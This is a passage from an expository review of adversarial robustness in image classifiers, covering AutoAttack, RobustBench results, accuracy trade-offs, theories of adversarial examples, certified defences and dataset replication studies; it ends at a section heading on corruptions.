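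The first was the fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far. The tester chooses only the number of steps.

The second fault lay in the loss. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 10, 6 and 2, and the first is correct. The correct class gets a probability of 98 percent. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no decision, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes exactly zero. PGD stops moving, and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss:

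DLR = −( z_y − max of the other scores ) / ( z₁ − z₃ )

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −4/8, or −0.5, before and after the multiplication. For one published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30 percent, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left an accuracy of 79.67 percent. With a version of the new loss that aims at particular wrong classes, it left 41.16 percent.

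AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the usual loss and the other the new one. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, keeping those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Combining different attacks helps because attacks with similar success rates often fool the network on different images, and because a defense that stops one kind of search seldom stops them all. On a k-winners-take-all network with a clean accuracy of 79.28 percent, FAB did not lower accuracy, Auto-PGD with the usual loss lowered it to 39.99 percent, Square Attack lowered it to 20.44 percent, and the four together lowered it to 18.50 percent.

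Croce and Hein retested 49 published models that involved no randomness and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One MNIST defense fell from 64.25 percent to zero. The only model that did not fall was within 0.03 points of its reported figure, which came from an attack that required far more computation. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04 percent to 44.04, and several defenses that had been presented as more robust than this network proved less robust.

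The k-winners-take-all results also show the limit of an automatic test. AutoAttack left the defense with 18.50 percent accuracy, while the hand-built attack of Tramèr and colleagues, at almost the same budget, left it with 0.16 percent. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. Defenses that spoil gradients also still appear. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) proposes a classifier that compares an image's features with typical features of each class, some of which it computes afresh for each batch of images. Wang warns that this design obscures gradients, so a naive test would make it look more secure than it is, and that testing it therefore requires attack images made on several substitute models. This warning is a sign of progress, but the test is still the designer's own, and given the history of the thirteen defenses, it seems wise to wait for an independent one.

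### The standings in 2026

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model it lists, under a fixed dataset and budget, so its figures can be compared with one another, unlike the claims in separate papers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy on unaltered images all 186 robust models in RobustBench's four rankings give up. The table shows the results as of July 2026. Each gap is an average over all the models in a ranking, and a minus sign means the robust models are less accurate.

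| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Leader: clean accuracy | Leader: robust accuracy | Best ordinary model: clean accuracy | Mean gap to best ordinary model | Mean gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | −12.01 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | −7.71 points | −4.04 points |
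| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | −29.47 points | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 contains tiny photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. All four leading models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's internal features after training. RobustBench had no models newer than 2024, so the table may not include later progress.

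On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04 percent, the best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 59.53 percent, and the current leader has 75.28 percent. AutoAttack produced all three figures, so the improvement is real. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most four steps out of 255 can still make the leading ImageNet model misclassify at least 38 percent of images, including the 21 percent it misclassifies without an attack. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, and a later section covers guaranteed lower bounds.

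### What robustness costs

Papers on robust models usually give the clean accuracy of the new model but not that of a comparable ordinary one, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost in making the model robust. In Bunzel's comparison, the average robust model is between 7.7 and 29.5 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. Even the leading robust model on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 misclassifies 6.4 percent of unaltered images, nearly 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5 percent.

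That comparison overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use different and better architectures. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found average gaps of 4.0 to 14.0 points. These estimates are fairer but cover only the 90 robust models whose exact architecture had a published figure for an ordinary model. For another 94, Bunzel used a related architecture. With those included, the gaps range from 3.5 to 17.5 points. The comparison could also understate the loss of accuracy in places, because about a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had additional training data, which would normally have raised an ordinary model's accuracy as well.

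Robust models now lose less accuracy on clean images than they used to. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged a clean accuracy of 62.56 percent, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.35 percent. Two robust models each exceed an ordinary model of matching architecture by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the system closest to the best ordinary model combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and trails by 4.27 points.

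Adversarial training also changes other properties of a model. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured nine qualities of 326 ImageNet models and compared adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts. The adversarially trained models relied more on shape and less on texture, and lost less accuracy on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of picture. Their accuracy and confidence also varied more from class to class, so adversarial training may reduce accuracy much more for some kinds of object than for others. Hesse and colleagues used weaker attacks than AutoAttack for the main study but report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

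A developer has to weigh a guaranteed loss of accuracy on everyday images against a gain that matters only if someone attacks. The loss is hard to justify for a photo album, but a drop of several points may be justified for a system that determined people want to deceive, provided that the attacks they can make resemble those in the test.

### Whether small changes are the right target

That condition is the main point of dispute. Someone trying to get past a classifier has no reason to stay within 8 brightness steps per value. They could rotate or crop the picture, paste something over it or send a different one. Researchers use the budget because it is convenient. Mądry and colleagues themselves called better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research. Athalye and colleagues add that training against L-infinity changes gives only limited robustness to changes measured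 in other ways.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object to equating robustness with accuracy under one attack protocol, because nobody can foresee all the conditions and attacks that a model will meet in use. They also point out that attack testing is slow. On a single H100, a powerful graphics processor, AutoAttack needed 5.4 hours to test the leading ImageNet model on 1,000 images. Their alternative, which involves no attack, computes one gradient per image and measures how well the pixels to which the model is most sensitive line up with the edges in the image. With a handful of unlabelled public images, it ordered about 84 percent of pairs of models in the same way as attack-based tests did, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is useful for screening many models quickly, but it only ranks them. Its credibility also comes from agreement with the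 attacks it is meant to complement, so it would be hard to know whether a disagreement revealed something the attacks had missed or was an error.

One argument for the bounded test is that an attacker who can edit the image file at will can always choose a small edit. Robust accuracy against that attacker therefore can't be higher than robust accuracy at 8/255, and a model that fails the bounded test also fails the harder one. Passing proves much less, because the attacker can make other edits. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who can't set individual pixel values. Someone with only a printed sticker may be unable to produce the faint pattern that AutoAttack finds, so a model could fail the bounded test and still resist the sticker. Physical trials are needed to find out whether it does.

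A low RobustBench score is a sound reason to distrust a model whose inputs an adversary can edit digitally, while a high score removes only that concern. Neither score predicts how often the model will fail on a road or in a shop, where inputs vary in ways that no perturbation budget describes.

### People and robust models on the same images

This approach assumes that changes that fool networks don't affect people. The evidence is usually only that people still recognise images made to fool a network, which is a lenient test of human vision because those images weren't designed to fool people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, recall the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that biological vision may also have weaknesses, unique to each observer. These would be hard to find because an experimenter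 cannot readily search for the images that fool one particular person.

Their experiment, published in November 2026, shows how much difference such a search makes. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce pictures on which two of them disagreed. For example, one model would be confident that a picture showed a lion while the other was confident that it showed a race car. The six pairs of models and eight classes gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

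Each model matched the participants' choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time on the pictures designed around its own disagreements. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the pictures were not simply meaningless. The mismatch between models and participants held even for pictures on which all ten people agreed.

Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. The two models in a pair gave opposite answers to every picture, so each human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four models had to be close to 50 percent whatever people chose. But one model could still have scored well above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one model's probabilities, that model scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent. No model stood out in this way with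 the human participants.

A fairer comparison uses models that the search did not target. When each of the four models judged pictures designed around the other three, they agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench, which played no part in making the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The search had not targeted the participants either, so this 14-point difference is the best evidence in the study that robust models draw the boundaries between classes in different places from people. Agreement was lower for targeted models, at 50 percent rather than about 67. This is a reason for caution about the human figure too, since no one knows how far it would fall if an experimenter could target a person.

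These results are consistent with the robust accuracies in the table, because adversarial training constrains a model's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and these pictures lay outside it. Among the seventeen models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, although seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest link. The experiment included only robust models, so it does not show whether adversarial training brings a model closer to human judgement than ordinary training does. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work in which people shown small images tended to agree with an adversarially trained model rather than an ordinary one.

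### Vision-language models under attack

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. They have no fixed list of classes, and RobustBench does not rank them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD on two models with published parameters, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, both well behind the models of late 2026. Each model answered 500 questions about photographs.

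| Largest change per value | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Both models lost accuracy to changes too small to notice easily, but the table gives no reliable measure of how robust either model is. They lost 8 to 10 points, whereas ordinary classifiers collapse to zero at 8/255, and Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama may be the more robust of the two at large budgets. However, the symptoms listed by Athalye and colleagues suggest that the attack may have been too weak to support these comparisons. With a budget of 255/255 the attack could have replaced the photograph entirely, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly, and Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255. Either the attack was far from the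 strongest possible, or people could answer many of the questions without seeing the picture, or both. The scoring rule was also generous, since it accepted any answer that contained a correct one. Llama's score on unaltered images was far below the 75.2 percent that its developer, Meta, reports, which Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up.

A 2026 competition gave attackers more reason to try hard. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 54 teams attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes, each made up of six camera images. The second phase used 200 scenes and two models, one of which the organisers kept hidden. For each question, the organisers scored the attack as 100 minus the model's mark, then lowered that score if the altered images no longer resembled the originals or if the team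 had added text to the question.

The winning score was 76.63. Deductions can only lower a score, so the two models' answers must have earned an average mark of 23.37 or less. A language model marked the answers. The leaderboard has no marks for the same questions with unaltered images, so readers can't tell from it how much of the failure the attack caused.

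## Mathematical explanations and guarantees

Attack tests measure how often small changes fool a network without explaining why such changes exist. The linear argument explains how tiny changes can add up to a large shift in a score, but not why training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see. Later explanations address that question. Separately, researchers try to prove mathematically that no change within a budget can alter a network's answer.

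### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the image can reverse, and that attackers can exploit this. Their argument assumes that photographs contain such patterns and that training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a person could see it.

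A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with Δ the set of allowed changes, a feature is

useful if E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robustly useful if E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To test the second premise, they built a training set in which only non-robust features should help. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class and altered the image within an L2 budget of 0.5 so that an ordinary network would predict that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted set of ImageNet classes.

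| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. Guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10, so a score of 43.7 percent means that the network learned something about real cats from the faint alterations. This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features.

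With random targets, an attack might also slightly strengthen visible features, and the new network could learn from those. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5 percent accuracy on normal test images. Robust features may therefore account for a good part of the 63.3 percent. With the fixed rule, the same method reached only 6.81 percent, so the objection does not affect that result.

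Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed attacks to fool one network while ten others still recognised the correct class. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the attacks fooled the target network 98.6 percent of the time but transferred to a new network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for ordinary PGD. A network trained on these images with shifted labels scored 2.5 percent on normal test images, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to useful features, and that their account predicts that networks won't learn useful features from alterations that don't transfer. Both points are fair, and they leave non-robust features as one of several causes of adversarial examples.

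Nakkiran also trained a vulnerable network on data with no fragile patterns. The images were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10 percent of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18, a common network design, until it fitted 99.9 percent of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels. Changes of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. This supports Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting can cause adversarial examples.

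In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, that contained only non-robust features. Networks trained with labels reached 64.5 percent of the accuracy they reached with natural images. For contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered versions of the same picture, the figure was 7.4 percent. With robust features, the figures were 88.0 and 77.5 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the original claim but doesn't refute it, because many image classifiers learn from labels.

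### Features packed into too few dimensions

A ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal numbers, so it cannot give every class a direction at right angles to all the others. Evidence for one class therefore also affects the scores of others. Researchers call this packing of features into fewer dimensions superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) worked out the best attack on a small linear network that had to use superposition. PGD found almost the same attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. Attacks transferred between networks 5 percent of the time when the networks arranged their features differently and 98 percent of the time when the arrangements had converged. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition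 is enough to cause vulnerability but is not necessary for it. For photographs, they tested networks with an added bottleneck to force superposition, and a variant without one.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) links this idea to non-robust features. Elimadi trained a toy network to reconstruct 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, from 20 internal numbers. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this outcome likely, because the weak features never exceeded 0.2 and the attack budget works out at about 1, so the attacker could easily overwhelm them. Elimadi did not test the idea on image classifiers.

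### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial problem to show that, for some data, making a model robust unavoidably lowers its accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

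When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, so it classifies 99.87 percent of cases correctly, compared with 95 percent for the strong feature. If an attacker shifts every feature by 2η, or 0.06, toward the wrong class, the mean of the average becomes −0.03y and its accuracy falls to 0.13 percent. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign, and its accuracy stays at 95 percent.

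Tsipras and colleagues prove that, however much training data is used, a classifier with clean error of at most e has robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19 percent robust accuracy. This is because in 5 percent of cases, the strong feature is wrong while the weak features together indicate the right answer. A classifier with 1 percent clean error can get at most a fifth of these cases wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. In the other 95 percent of cases, the attacker can reverse the weak features and create an identical disagreement. The classifier will then be right in at most a fifth of those cases, which is 19 percent of all cases.

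The proof assumes that small changes can make examples of one class look like genuine examples of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L-infinity, or about 54 of 255 steps, far more than the usual budget of 8. Three other datasets were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

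They then proved that a classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate if the classes are separated. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each image the label of the class containing the nearest possible image. An image of a dog is at distance 0 from the dog class and at least 2r from the cat class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from the cat class, so its label stays the same.

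The proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier, because the rule needs every possible picture of a dog or cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured separation in finite collections, while the theorem concerns the full distribution. They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy, since robust networks did much worse on test images than on training images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed that gap. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but developers still lose accuracy with the methods they have.

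### The dimension argument

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that networks are fragile because they accept far too many images as members of each class. They considered the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still looked like noise.

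They estimated the dimension of each set in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. It equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in all the directions available to a CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary network it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The second method, which uses the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 with 20, which mixes the two measures, but the gap is enormous on either one. Still, the participation ratio measures how widely samples spread, and a thin thread that wound through every direction would also score highly. The figure of 3,060 does not prove that the set fills nearly all of image space.

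To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the squared gap between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 509. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. However, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The model therefore explains why a larger dimension brings the set closer, but not why networks fail at such small budgets.

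Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to above 70 percent. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets that lay farther from random images. The most robust had participation ratios of about 250, still far above 10. A few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of about 80 to 140, produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

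This correlation is what the hypothesis predicts, but it does not establish that high dimension causes fragility. None of the networks was trained to reduce dimension, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness independently. The threshold of 90 percent may also contribute to the correlation, because it excludes more of the inputs that a robust network assigns to a class. Ordinary networks often give their answers probabilities of 95 percent or more, while robust ones typically give 60 to 70 percent even when they are right. A better test would reduce the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and check whether robust accuracy rises.

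### A theorem about untrained networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that small adversarial changes exist for convolutional networks with random weights. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. The theorem covers networks with two classes and weights drawn from a normal distribution, as is common before training starts, but not trained networks. For any fixed image with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step reverses the network's answer with probability at least 0.95.

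The length of this step does not grow with N, the number of pixel values in the image. If most of those values are not close to zero, the step's size relative to the image is proportional to 1/√N. For a 224 by 224 color image, that is 1/388 times a constant that depends on the architecture. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough image and layers that do not widen much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU.

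In outline, the proof goes as follows. With high probability, the network's output at the image is at most a constant a in absolute value, and its gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Moving that distance along the gradient therefore shifts the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

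A random network's answers are unrelated to what a picture shows, so an attacker has no correct classification to spoil. But the theorem shows that a network can be this sensitive before it has seen any data, so non-robust features cannot be the only source of sensitivity. Experiments are needed to determine whether training preserves or removes the sensitivity.

### Guarantees from random noise

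*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provides the most widely applicable guarantee. Its method turns any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often for the noisy copies.

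Suppose the classifier assigns class A to 90 percent of an image's noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image, all the copies shift with it. The guarantee has to hold wherever the boundary of class A lies, so the calculation uses the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's path. Only the noise along that path then matters, and it follows a normal distribution. For 90 percent of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the image, so the attacker has to move the image at least that far before A loses its majority.

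In general, if the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this is only about 3 steps per colour value, so the certificate does not cover every attack at 8/255. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody who knows only p_A and p_B can guarantee a larger radius.

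Testers have to estimate these probabilities from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and allows a 0.1 percent chance that the estimate is too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the test shows only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 0.8 at the paper's noise level of 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but obscures more of the image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with 67 percent clean accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12 percent, using a classifier with 44 percent clean accuracy.

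Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated radius will alter the label. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7 percent on ImageNet at 1.5. At a radius of 2, it reports 12.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 24.8 percent on ImageNet. These results beat every method in the paper's comparison, but they may not be records. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that methods using diffusion models, which can remove noise from images, still lead on ImageNet. Its method is less accurate there but runs 9 to 12 times faster.

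### Guarantees from the network itself

Another approach limits how much a network's output can change when the image changes. If the score for a two-class decision changes by at most K times the L2 size of any change to the image, then a score of s guarantees the answer up to a radius of |s|/K. This certificate involves no sampling and no chance of error, but finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a valid K, but ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024. A score of 0.8 would then guarantee a radius of less than 0.001, even if the true radius were much larger.

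Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building the network from operations that never enlarge a change in their input, such as rotations and shifts. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, they improve certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percent over earlier ones. A developer has to design and train the network this way from the start, so the method can't certify an existing classifier.

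Formal verification analyses a given network's calculations. Exact methods determine whether any allowed change to the input alters the answer, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had scaled them beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Faster methods compute a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. If one input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.1 to 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5. These methods certify an image if the correct class scores higher than every other class for all values in the computed ranges.

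These ranges can be much too wide. If two neurons both copy an input between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but simple range arithmetic gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so a network can fail certification even when no attack exists. Developers therefore train networks to keep the ranges narrow. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way, gradually raising the training radius to 8/255. For ImageNet, the paper uses randomized smoothing. Range-based verification can thus handle a moderately large network on small images if the network is trained for it, but it is still far from being able to verify an arbitrary large vision model.

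### Fog and new cameras

A certificate covers only images within a fixed distance of one particular image. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, brightening every colour value by a single step out of 255 changes the image by an L2 distance of 1.52, more than twice the radius of 0.64 in the worked case. Fog that lightened every value by 40 steps would change it by about 61. The classifier may still recognise the foggy scene, but the certificate does not show whether it will. A picture from a new camera usually has no certified image close to it.

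The smoothed classifier could compute a new certificate for the foggy photograph, but this would guarantee only that its answer stays the same under small changes. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign in fog for another sign, the certificate means that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but like clean accuracy, it applies only to images from the same distribution as the test set.

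## Tests on new, corrupted and unusual images

Researchers test how a classifier handles images from outside its original test set by collecting or creating new ones. In the mildest test, they repeat the procedure that produced the original test set, without deliberately changing anything, and check whether the classifier scores as well on the new images.

### New images from the old sources

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Developers had compared models on the same test images for almost ten years, and many had tuned their designs to raise the score. The models might therefore have become suited to those particular images, which is called adaptive overfitting.

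For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two graduate students took the place of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, picked out the photographs that showed each class, and the researchers sampled 10,000 of them.

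Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. For each dataset, the table lists a weak model, a mid-range one and the strongest.

| Test set | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, a method older than deep networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points |
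| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |

With test sets of this size, chance shifts accuracy by only about one percentage point either way. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop in accuracy on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress.

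The ranking of the models barely changed, however, and a straight line fitted the results well. In percentages,

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that for each point models gained on the old images, they gained more than one point on the new ones. If developers had merely been fitting their models to the old test images, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues therefore think adaptive overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop, although they could not rule out a form of it that affected every model about equally. Adversarial training made no difference, as the robust CIFAR-10 network built by Mądry and colleagues fell almost exactly on the line.

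### How the choice of images affects the score

If the models had not overfitted to the old test images, the new images were probably harder. Recht and colleagues measured each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled. The first, described above, was meant to match the original test set. Its average selection frequency was 0.73, against 0.71 for the original, but accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average. The second included only images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. The third used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between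 the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the first set did not really match the original. Recht and colleagues had about ten workers judge each image, and the Flickr pool probably contained many unclear photographs. Some of these scored well by luck and entered the new test set as matches for images that were truly clear. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the flaw with coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each, about one in 1,024 will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as rigged coins that always land heads, but they will average five heads in the next ten flips.

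To check, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The workers selected the original images 85.2 percent of the time and the replacements 80.7 percent of the time, so the replacements were less clear. After correcting for this, they attributed about 8.1 points of an average drop of 11.7 to the flawed matching, leaving 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained. The remainder depends on the statistical method, and a simpler correction left 4.6 points. But the mechanism itself has good support. When they repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten, which adds noise, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected.

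Most of the drop on ImageNet therefore came from photographs that people also find less typical of their labels. Even so, people classified the old and new ImageNet images about equally well in an experiment cited in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, by Rohan Taori and colleagues. The new photographs may make people hesitate a little more without leading them to make the errors that networks make.

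### Fog, blur and compression

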